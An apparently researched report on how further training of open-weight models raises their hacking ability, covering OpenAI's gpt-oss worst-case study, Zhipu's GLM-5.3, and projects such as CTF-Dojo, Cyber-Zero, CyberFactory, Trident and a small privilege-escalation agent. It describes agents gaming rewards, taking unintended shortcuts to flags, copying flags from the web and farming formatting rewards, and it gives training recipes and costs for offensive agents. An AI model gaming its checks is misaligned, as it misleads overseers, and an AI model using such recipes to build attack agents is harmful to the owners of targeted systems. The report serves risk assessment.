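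The choice of training tasks also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills improved each one, but the models usually failed on problems that required combining two of them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped much less with combined tasks. A published environment with long, realistic tasks may therefore be more useful to a trainer than many short exercises.

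### Why reliability matters more in long tasks

Even if RL only made each step more reliable, it could still improve an agent's performance greatly. If a task has t steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pᵗ. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore raises the success rate on a 20-step task from about 12% to 82%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

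H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

By this calculation, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. The increase from 99% to 99.9%, less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that every step is equally hard and that one mistake ruins the task. When Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial task of keeping a running total of numbers from a list, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect. When earlier mistakes lead to later ones, long tasks are harder than the formula implies.

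Long tasks are easier for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. If the agent with 90% accuracy notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 95% per step and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%, even though its first choice at each step is no better than before. Repairs use up turns, which would explain why the RL agents of Zhu and colleagues lost their lead when turns were scarce.

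By the same arithmetic, RL could teach a model to complete tasks that its developers could not observe the base model completing. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about once in a million attempts. Developers would see no successes in any realistic experiment, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. But a two-step version succeeds 25% of the time, so training can begin there and move on to longer tasks as the steps become reliable.

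*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended models' abilities from artificial arithmetic problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine. Accuracy then levelled off at 50% to 60% in models that had learned only one way of reasoning. A model that had seen two ways before RL did better, because RL could select between them.

### In what sense is the base model a ceiling?

A ceiling on what a base model can do is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that the base model gave the RL model's individual commands nearly as high a probability as its own. But over a whole successful attempt, the RL model assigned its own text a probability roughly 10⁹⁹ times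 higher than the base model did. This isn't a ratio of success rates, since many different texts can solve a task, but it does show that a model can give every step a reasonable probability and still almost never produce the whole sequence.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reinforce only what the model sometimes does during training, so a strong base model is valuable and RL alone rarely produces a new strategy. The trained agent may still do more than the base model visibly does, because learning short tasks can help it learn longer ones, and a few demonstrations can provide a first success when the model hasn't had one.

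How much the gain in reliability matters to an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An agent that succeeds 12% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen attempts, slightly better than a single attempt by an agent that succeeds 82% of the time. Someone testing an exploit on their own copy of a program can easily make fourteen attempts and may not need RL. Against a live network, where a failed attempt might alert the defenders, the more reliable agent has an advantage, whether or not RL taught it to do anything its base model could not.

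A base model's benchmark score also doesn't show how capable the model can become with training. According to *Primitives and Paths*, models that already check their work and backtrack gain more from identical training than models that don't, so two models with similar scores can perform very differently after training. Finding out how capable a particular model can become requires training it.

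## What happened when large open models were trained further for hacking?

Further training has had very different effects on the hacking ability of large open models. In 2025 OpenAI trained one of its own open-weight models on hacking tasks and measured almost no improvement. A year later Zhipu gave a much larger open model a new round of post-training that included security tasks, and the model's scores more than doubled on tests of exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack).

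### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. The larger version has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an adversary who has technical skill, good reinforcement learning (RL) infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers played this adversary, using OpenAI's internal RL software.

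The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string by exploiting a flaw. The agent worked in a container with standard security tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. For the final test, they held back professional-level challenges and five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must chain together several steps of an attack.

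Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. The trained model scored three percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model completed any of the ranges unaided. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories from a precursor of o3, and a harness in which the model proposed several next actions and picked the best. Neither gained more than four points.

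The same study found clear gains in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing requests and had a browser. Neither change helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and the trained version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made errors with its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. The researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles didn't fix these problems, since gpt-oss had already had extensive agent training.

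OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12), which may have hidden some improvement. If training doubled the chance of solving a challenge from 20% to 40% per attempt, pass@12 would rise only from 93% to 99.8%. Improvement on hard challenges would still be visible, since doubling the chance from 1% to 2% would raise pass@12 from 11% to 22%. The result is good evidence that training didn't greatly widen the range of challenges gpt-oss could solve within 12 attempts, but weaker evidence that it left first-try success unchanged.

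The researchers also estimated how far an attacker could get by retrying. They fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success per attempt and α allows for repeated attempts tending to fail in the same way. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. By extrapolation, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

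OpenAI acknowledged the experiment's weaknesses. The training set was small and contained no real-world zero-days, flaws a program's maker doesn't yet know about. The harnesses were simple. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including one to try stronger harnesses. The study tested a narrow set of tasks on one model, and a different set might have added more capability.

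### How Zhipu trained GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model has about 750 billion parameters and is built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Zhipu attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. The table shows results from the model card, *GLM-5.3*, with the ExploitGym counts converted to percentages.

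| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards an exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
| ExploitGym (exploitation tasks done in six hours) | 4.5% | 15.0% | 3.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |
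| Agents' Last Exam (general agent tasks) | 23.8% | 28.5% | 1.3 |

The last column uses odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because a score of 77.2% cannot double. Odds allow a fairer comparison between easy and hard tests. They are only rough for ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for milestones on the way to an exploit, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% doesn't mean it finished more than half of the exploits. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks, up from 39, but still failed 85%.

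Zhipu's documentation, also titled *GLM-5.3*, describes how the company used agents to produce its training tasks, though people still did a meaningful share of the work. Research agents collected patterns from real professional work and turned them into environments with many dependent steps, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. Another agent attempted each task to confirm that it was solvable. For some tasks, Zhipu also generated the checker automatically, without access to the reference solution, and looked through agents' attempts for shortcuts to the reward, which it then closed. A checker had to accept a correct solution and reject both an untouched environment and an unsolved one.

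Zhipu added data and environments for finding vulnerabilities to the model's training mix, and it expected the model to get better at finding them. It calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" because it did not expect the skill to keep growing so fast as training continued, or the model to start planning whole chains of exploitation. AI researchers often use the word more strictly, for an ability nobody trained a model to have. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which also reported that Zhipu would hold back the weights for two weeks, described the training as deliberate practice on security tasks in controlled environments. The two accounts are compatible if the practice was in finding flaws and the unexpected part was exploiting them.

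It's unclear how much the security tasks contributed. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* quotes Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie describing the model as "built to code", and the largest gain in the table is on a general test of command-line work. Exploitation is also long, fiddly command-line work, so better general skill could explain much of the improvement. Zhipu's account doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the security tasks, which would settle the question. If general software training was mostly responsible, a developer could produce a strong hacking agent without using any hacking environments.

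### How reliable are Zhipu's figures?

Zhipu ran the hacking tests itself. The notes on its model card give the harness and settings for GLM-5.3's hacking scores but not for GLM-5.2's, so a difference in testing could account for part of the gain. Outside evidence makes it unlikely that such a difference explains most of the gain. The US standards agency NIST measured another Chinese model, Kimi K3, at 32% on ExploitBench, which matches the 32.2% Zhipu's card gives for that model. Japan's AI safety institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An analysis from Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also found strong exploit-building skill and weak safeguards.

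Zhipu also reports 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, counted after experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. This is evidence that the skill carries over from benchmarks to real software. But the work with outside security teams began after GLM-5.2, and the total doesn't separate what the new training added from what the older model could already find.

### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.1

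Two earlier Zhipu models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, also share a base model. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze, GLM-5 scored 43.2% on the public CyberGym leaderboard and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7%, a gain of 25.5 points. The previous step, from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, added 19.7 points with both a new base model and new post-training. So a round of post-training raised the score at least as much as a change of model generation had.

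A leaderboard is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because time limits and the harness, the software that directs the model, may differ between entries. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of IronCurtain, an open-source harness, argues that much of the skill people credit to frontier models comes from the harness. The developer describes using IronCurtain to find zero-days with GLM-5.1 as well as with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

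The discoveries show that GLM-5.1 could find unknown flaws with suitable help, but not how much the harness contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model without it. In OpenAI's experiment, a harness raised gpt-oss's score by only a few points, but that harness was much simpler than a workflow designed for vulnerability research. A good harness probably helps most when the model can already do the individual steps.

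Attackers might have gotten some of GLM-5.3's extra skill without the new training, by building a better harness for GLM-5.2. Zhipu's figures don't include GLM-5.2 in the best possible harness, so we can't tell from them how much.

### Why did one model improve so much more?

The most convincing explanation is that Zhipu's training covered the skills that gpt-oss lacked. OpenAI found that its agent failed mainly at managing time, using tools and persisting with a good approach. A CTF challenge gives an agent some practice in these skills, but several days of engineering work gives it far more. Zhipu trained on a broad range of long tasks as well as on security, whereas OpenAI's hacking run used a few hundred security puzzles. The large gain on Terminal-Bench 3.0 fits this explanation.

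The starting models differed too. GLM-5.3 has more than six times as many parameters as gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 already solved most of CyberGym and a few dozen exploitation tasks, so RL could reinforce its successes even on fairly hard security work. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tested couldn't complete any of the ranges, so training it on the ranges themselves would probably have achieved little.

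Zhipu's training tasks were probably also closer to its tests. It trained the model to find vulnerabilities and then tested it on real ones, while OpenAI's tasks covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real zero-days. Zhipu also reported single attempts on CyberGym and ExploitGym instead of the best of 12, so its scores fully reflect any improvement in reliability.

Data from stronger models might be part of the answer, but the evidence is thin. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, suspected Zhipu of distilling it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* mentions a similar allegation about GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6. It also reports that GLM-5.1 beat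 Opus 4.6 on a private set of ten break-in scenarios, which would be surprising if GLM-5.1 had only imitated it. Even if Zhipu did copy outputs for GLM-5.2, that wouldn't explain the additional skill of GLM-5.3, which started from the same base. OpenAI's experience suggests that a small set of good trajectories isn't enough, since those from the o3 precursor didn't improve gpt-oss.

No one has tested these explanations directly. Training GLM-5.2 on OpenAI's 264 challenges would show how much the starting model matters, and training gpt-oss in Zhipu's environments would show how much the tasks matter. Without such experiments, the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

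### What does this mean for outsiders?

GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that post-training can add a great deal of hacking skill to a large open model, but it doesn't show that a small group could do the same. Zhipu is a well-funded laboratory with its own large computing clusters, research staff and pipeline for producing training environments. Outsiders can download its training framework and read about its agent training in *GLM-5*, but they don't have the data it trained on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Zhipu applied GLM-5.2's method to a larger and more varied set of environments without disclosing the training data. Zhipu's own account of the model also omits the number of environments, the share devoted to security and the computing power it used.

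OpenAI's result is more informative about outsiders using public materials. OpenAI's researchers had better RL software than almost any attacker and still gained little from training gpt-oss on public CTF challenges, so a less capable group using the same model and challenges would probably have done no better. This inference covers only gpt-oss and that kind of training data. GLM-5.2 had far more room to improve than a similar test on a few hundred puzzles might have revealed, so a failed attempt of this kind doesn't establish a limit for open models in general.

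Zhipu's release also gave outsiders the trained model without the recipe. A recipe would now matter only to someone trying to improve GLM-5.3 further or to get similar skill from a model that is cheaper to run.

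## What do open hacking environments and trajectory datasets supply?

Zhipu did not release the training data behind GLM-5.3, but university and company researchers have published hacking tasks, programs that check the results, and trajectories of agents at work, all of which can be used to train hacking agents. Models with 8 to 397 billion parameters have improved considerably on security tests after training on such material. Most of that training was imitation, not reinforcement learning (RL), and the resulting models were not much better than open models that people could already download.

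### Why security suits automatic training

Security has an unusually large amount of public practice material. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions between January and August 2025. Players often publish step-by-step write-ups of how they solved each exercise. Public records also cover real software flaws. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. A research dataset called ARVO packages over 6,100 of them so that anyone can reproduce the failures.

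A program can also judge success. In a CTF exercise it only has to compare the string that the agent submits with the hidden one. Real flaws need a slightly cleverer test, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, applied to 1,507 old vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The agent receives the source code and a short description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The checker runs that input on two versions of the program, one from before the developers fixed the flaw and one from after:

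success = (the input crashes the old version) and (the input does not crash the fixed version)

An input that crashes both versions has triggered a different flaw, so it doesn't count. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, but judging the agent's answer takes no human time.

Public releases therefore supply tasks and checkers, which RL needs, and trajectories, which are enough for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tasks probably stay useful longer than trajectories, because a trainer can reuse them with every new base model, while a trajectory is only as good as the model that produced it.

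### Learning from recorded attempts

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Monash University and Amazon turned 658 exercises from past competitions into environments, using a teaching archive that Arizona State University maintains. Preparing one environment by hand can take an expert an hour. The researchers had a language model write the configuration files, which took half a second per exercise on average.

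Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the exercises, sometimes with a relevant write-up as a hint. Together they solved 274. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two successful attempts per exercise, leaving 486 trajectories, and trained three Qwen3 models to imitate them. They did not use RL but named it as a natural next step.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved its first-try success rate from 22.0% to 31.9% across three capture-the-flag (CTF) benchmarks. The conference abstract of the CTF-Dojo paper gives the largest gain as 11.6 points, but the results table in the latest version shows 9.9.

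| Benchmark | Exercises | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (secondary-school level) | 91 | 60 | 76 |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 192 | 9 | 20 |
| Cybench (professional level) | 40 | 2 | 7 |

Half of the 32 additional solutions were to secondary-school exercises, and the trained model still failed about 90% of the university ones.

Even so, this is a much better result than OpenAI got from training gpt-oss on 264 CTF exercises. The most likely reason is that Qwen3-32B started as a weaker agent than gpt-oss, so a few hundred examples of working through a long task could teach it a lot.

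The same team also tried to produce training data without environments. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 public write-ups and had two copies of DeepSeek-V3 act out the solutions. One copy played the contestant, and the other simulated the computer by making up a plausible response to each command, so no commands were actually run. The second copy was given the write-up so that it could keep its responses consistent and offer a hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept 9,464 of these simulated sessions and used them for SFT.

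Qwen3-32B improved from 22.0% to 33.4%, a gain of 11.4 points. (An earlier version of the paper gave 13.1 as the largest gain.) CTF-Dojo achieved most of that improvement with about a twentieth as many trajectories, so attempts in a real environment seem to be much better training data. But Cyber-Zero matters more for anyone hoping to limit the supply, because it uses write-ups that contestants have been posting for years. A trainer can use those even if every hacking environment is private.

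*Cyber-Zero* also has some evidence on whether general software training is enough to produce hacking skill, a question that GLM-5.3 left open. A 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had specialised in software repair solved 12.7% of the CTF exercises, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that three models specialised in software repair reproduced no more than 2% of the CyberGym flaws. Narrow training on software repair apparently didn't transfer to hacking, but these were small models from 2024 and 2025, and Zhipu's training covered a far broader range of work.

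### A larger model and a surprising teacher

In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied imitation to a much bigger model and to real vulnerabilities. They built tasks from ARVO, OSS-Fuzz and public vulnerability records, and had the teacher model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, attempt them. They gave it a written procedure, without solutions, for inspecting a program, exploring possible inputs and checking the evidence. With the procedure, GLM-5.2 solved 46.5% of CyberGym tasks in 15 minutes each, compared with 43.3% in an hour each without it.

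The researchers used 256 processors to train Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, on the successful trajectories, and called the result OpenAegis. With an hour per task, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym tasks on the first try, up from 29.6% for the original model. It follows the procedure without having seen it, and it beat its teacher by almost 15 percentage points. A student model can outperform its teacher when it learns only from the teacher's successes and the teacher had extra help achieving them.

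However, Zhipu reports a CyberGym score of 77.2% for GLM-5.2, compared with 43.3% here. The two tests used different harnesses and perhaps different time limits, and the 33.9-point gap between the scores is larger than the entire gain from Yang and colleagues' training. OpenAegis's score also varied with the harness, from 45.6% to 58.1% depending on how it shortened the record of a long attempt. The gain over Qwen 3.5 in one harness is therefore informative, but these results don't establish that OpenAegis is a better hacker than GLM-5.2 at its best.

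### Learning by reinforcement

Of these projects, only *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used RL. It trained a planner with 7 billion parameters to attack simulated company networks while an automated defender tried to protect them. The planner reads a summary of earlier attacks and proposes a strategy, a second model turns the strategy into code, and the simulator runs the code. The reward adds points for each machine the attacker compromises and subtracts points for failed moves. This partial credit helps with GRPO because eight poor strategies will usually earn slightly different rewards, and the model can learn from the differences. Training used two H200 processors, and a third ran the other models.

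Masukawa and colleagues published 13,744 trajectories of attack and defence, which give the planner varied situations to start from. Scripted attackers produced the trajectories, so they don't contain skilled hacking for a model to copy.

In the main result, the trained attacker "degrades" four defenders in one simulator by an average of 628%. The defenders' scores are penalties, so on average the penalties were about seven times as large as those against the standard scripted attacker. One defender's score, for example, went from −202 to −2,084. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model, in the same harness, increased the penalties by 183% on average. This comparison is good evidence that RL helped, particularly because the researchers counted the trained model's crashes but ignored the untrained model's.

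In the second simulator, the trained attacker cut the defender's score from 4,575 to 36. But a conventional RL attacker with no language model cut it to −66, so the language model gave no advantage there.

The planner learned tactics, concentrating on valuable machines and giving up on ones that looked like decoys. It did not learn to write exploits, because the simulator carries out break-ins as a ready-made move. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that abstract simulators have made it difficult to transfer trained behaviour elsewhere. It describes CyberWheel, one of the two simulators Trident uses, as an attempt to address this problem by pairing simulation with virtual machines. Masukawa and colleagues acknowledge that even moving to another simulator would require new prompts and a new reward.

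### Do better scores mean better hacking?

A model can do well on an old exercise because it remembers the answer. Lee and colleagues tested agents built on three models from 2024 and 2025. The agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the exercises in five live competitions, which had no published solutions yet. The live exercises may also have been harder. When the researchers gave an agent web search, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 63 cases in which it had copied a flag from the internet.

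To guard against this, Zhuo and colleagues removed three exercises from CTF-Dojo that also appeared in the tests. For *Cyber-Zero*, they excluded every write-up from the competitions that the tests drew on. Qwen3's pretraining data may still have included some of those write-ups. That would inflate the model's scores before and after the new training, so it would cast more doubt on the 31.9% than on the 9.9-point gain.

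The OpenAegis result is harder to trust. CyberGym took 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks from ARVO and the rest from OSS-Fuzz, and Yang and colleagues drew training tasks from both sources. They don't mention removing CyberGym's tasks from their training set. If the sets overlap, some of the 28.5-point gain comes from memorization. Wang and colleagues found that four models performed about equally well on flaws disclosed before and after the models' training cutoffs, which suggests that exposure to disclosed flaws during ordinary pretraining helps little. Training directly on solutions to the same tasks could help more. Testing on flaws disclosed after Yang and colleagues collected their data would show whether the gain depends on memorization.

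Agents also reach flags by unintended routes. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six recent models on 240 exercises. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a visible exploit. The others included flags left exposed and flags the model remembered. Many of these others were legitimate, however. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared in its reasoning.

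In training, a checker rewards a shortcut as much as an exploit. Milner and colleagues criticize CTF-Dojo for accepting trajectories by their flags without examining how the agents got them. Zhuo and colleagues did remove flags from the write-ups they used as hints. They also read a fifth of the trajectories to make sure the hints hadn't leaked into the agents' reasoning, but that check covers only one kind of shortcut.

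Some shortcuts are real hacking. On ExploitBench, the share of captured milestones that used the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% depending on the model, according to noze's article *GLM-5.3*. An agent that gets in through a different flaw makes the benchmark result misleading, but that flaw would be equally useful to an attacker.

### From a crash to a new vulnerability

CyberGym gives the agent a description of the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the vulnerabilities with this description, compared with 3.5% when given only the code. Attackers looking for unknown flaws have no description. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) therefore built a harder test, *CyberGym-E2E*, from 920 real vulnerabilities, in which an agent must find, trigger and then repair a flaw. The agents they tested were good at repairs but still struggled to find and trigger flaws.

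In the original CyberGym study, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed programs even after the developers had fixed the target flaw, but these led to only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. These numbers seem to show that most of what agents find is worthless. The noze article presents them as 84 crashes to sort through for every discovery and advises companies to plan their staffing around that ratio.

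That reading is too pessimistic about the agents, which weren't looking for new flaws and were working on old versions of the software. Only 35 of the 759 inputs still crashed the latest version, so later changes to the programs had already stopped most of the crashes. Wang and colleagues also searched deliberately for new flaws in current versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which yielded 7 new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 caused 56, which yielded 22. GPT-5 was also better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing known flaws when it reasoned at length, so a higher CyberGym score seems to go with a greater ability to find new ones, although two models are a small sample.

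CyberGym asks the agent only to crash a program, which falls far short of taking control of a system. It covers memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++, not stolen passwords or badly configured servers. Neither CyberGym nor a typical CTF exercise has a defender who notices failed attempts. Trident does, but its defenders' behaviour stays fixed while the attacker trains against them, whereas a human security team would adapt after the first intrusion. Masukawa and colleagues also trained a separate attacker for each defender.

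### What the authors released and why

| Project | Training method | What the authors released |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo | Imitation of 486 successful attempts | Code and data pipeline, promised on publication |
| Cyber-Zero | Imitation of 9,464 simulated sessions | Code |
| CyberFactory | Imitation of GLM-5.2's successes | Training tasks, and a model whose users "should be verified" |
| Trident | RL against frozen defenders | Code and 13,744 trajectories |

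Yang and colleagues are the only researchers discussed here who suggest restricting who may use their work. They do so in a footnote that doesn't explain who would verify the users, and their abstract announces the model's release without mentioning the restriction. They present the project as defensive and hope that openness will make the model's origins and limits easier to audit. Zhuo and colleagues avoided training on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models because those companies restrict distillation, not because of the risk of misuse.

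Wang and colleagues released CyberGym with the most concrete safeguards. They included only flaws that had been fixed for at least three months. They reported the new vulnerabilities to the developers and withheld the inputs that trigger them until a fix appeared or 90 days had passed. These rules protect people from the particular flaws in the collection but don't address the skill a model might acquire by practising on it.

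Zhuo and colleagues write in both papers that their methods could help attackers and lower the barrier to training a hacking agent, and that wide access to such capabilities is "imminent". They argue that open research with suitable safeguards will strengthen security overall, but they do not specify the safeguards. Their results suggest the immediate danger was modest. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone could download, scored 30.3% on the same three benchmarks with no extra training, against 31.9% and 33.4% for the two trained models. An attacker would mainly have gained a smaller model that is cheaper to run. However, the method can be repeated on a stronger base model, as Yang and colleagues did a year later on a different kind of task.

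Masukawa and colleagues make the most direct case for publishing. They expect the risk to grow as simulators come to resemble real networks, but they consider it unsafe to assume that adversaries won't develop the same methods independently, and they want defenders to train against adaptive attackers first. Their experiments show that the defenders they tested had learned to beat only a predictable opponent, but they don't address whether attackers would have built something like Trident without the researchers' help.

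## How far can a small team take a small open model?

A small team can train a small open model to do one kind of task very well, sometimes for a few hundred dollars of computing. The skill is usually weaker on other kinds of task, and newer open models often outperform the trained model within months.

### A software-repair agent on eight processors

Software repair is a harmless example with unusually well-documented training runs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on SWE-Gym, a public collection of repair tasks. Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 10,240 attempts. A run took 168 to 401 processor-hours, or roughly one to two days on a single machine with eight processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per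 processor-hour, each run would cost about $500 to $1,200.

The table shows first-try success, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Trained on the original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Trained on audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Neither test shares any projects with the training tasks, but SWE-bench Pro also uses different programming languages and a different harness. Training on the original tasks raised the model's score by three points on the test that more closely resembled them, but did not raise it on SWE-bench Pro.

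The audited tasks worked better because many of the original checkers were wrong. One task asked for a warning without specifying its text, but the checker accepted only one particular sentence. Zhang and colleagues had two leading closed models look for such faults and confirm them by running alternative fixes. Of the tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct solutions. In the original training set, the share was 74% among tasks that the 9-billion-parameter model never solved. When all eight attempts in a group fail, the checker is therefore often broken, and a bigger model or more attempts might not help.

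The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, or nearly $3,000 for the whole collection, which is more than any of the training runs cost at the assumed price. Zhang and colleagues published the audited tasks, so the next team can skip that expense. Recipes offer this kind of saving to a group with one machine. But even with the better tasks, the gain was only 5.4 points on one test and 2.4 on the other.

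### Why a narrow skill fits into a small model

A small model stores fewer facts and procedures than a large one, but a narrow task needs only a few of them. Once the model has learned those procedures, it mainly has to choose the right one and carry it out reliably, and RL is good at teaching both. Each practice attempt also takes less compute with a small model, and success is easier to check in some security tasks than in software repair, since an intruder either has or hasn't read a protected file.

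In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), Normann, Happe and colleagues at TU Wien used such a checker to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in privilege escalation. This means gaining administrator rights on a computer where the intruder already has an ordinary account. The researchers wrote software that generates new variations of ten kinds of weakness. They tested the model on 12 scenarios whose passwords, file locations and vulnerable programs they had kept out of training. Each model tried every scenario ten times, with up to 20 turns per attempt.

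| Model | Success rate | Running cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $0.004 |
| Qwen3 4B after SFT | 79.2% | $0.003 |
| Qwen3 4B after SFT and RL | 93.3% | $0.002 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open-weight) | 80.8% | $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 99.2% | $0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, closed) | 100% | $0.176 |

Training the final model cost $121 on four processors. That excludes the team's earlier comparison of six kinds of demonstration and four reward schemes, which a reader of the recipe can skip.

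Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek V4 Flash's successful attempts, and the small model never performed as well as DeepSeek. It became cheaper to run, though, and it fits on one consumer graphics card, while DeepSeek's weights take up about 160 gigabytes.

### Where the skill stops

After both stages of training, the Vienna model succeeded in every attempt at 11 of the 12 scenarios. It succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts at the remaining scenario, which involved a kind of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of training. Each time it failed, it recognised the weakness but couldn't exploit it fully within the limit. Gemma 4, with nearly eight times as many parameters and no special training, succeeded in all 10 attempts at that scenario. Normann and colleagues attribute this to facts the larger model had learned in pretraining. A single omitted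 weakness is a small sample, but the result fits the evidence that RL mostly strengthens what a model can already sometimes do.

More practice on the same tasks doesn't fix this, and can make it worse. The Vienna model kept succeeding on its practice scenarios, but its success on unseen variations fell from a peak of 90% to 87% after 1,000 steps. It fell from 90% to 75% under a reward scheme that favoured quick solutions. With that reward, the model often tried familiar attacks before seeing any sign that they would work. This works when the practice scenarios repeat the same few weaknesses, but it wastes turns on an unfamiliar computer.

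Zhang and colleagues saw a similar decline in software repair. On a development set, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% after 80. A team that copies a recipe therefore also needs a good set of unseen tasks to know when to stop training.

### Ciphers

Random-Crypto generates CTF exercises built around weak or misused ciphers. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, for 250 steps of GRPO on a single A100 processor. The model could write and run Python programs. They trained it only on easy exercises, because on harder ones it rarely found the answer and instead learned to collect the small rewards for tidy formatting.

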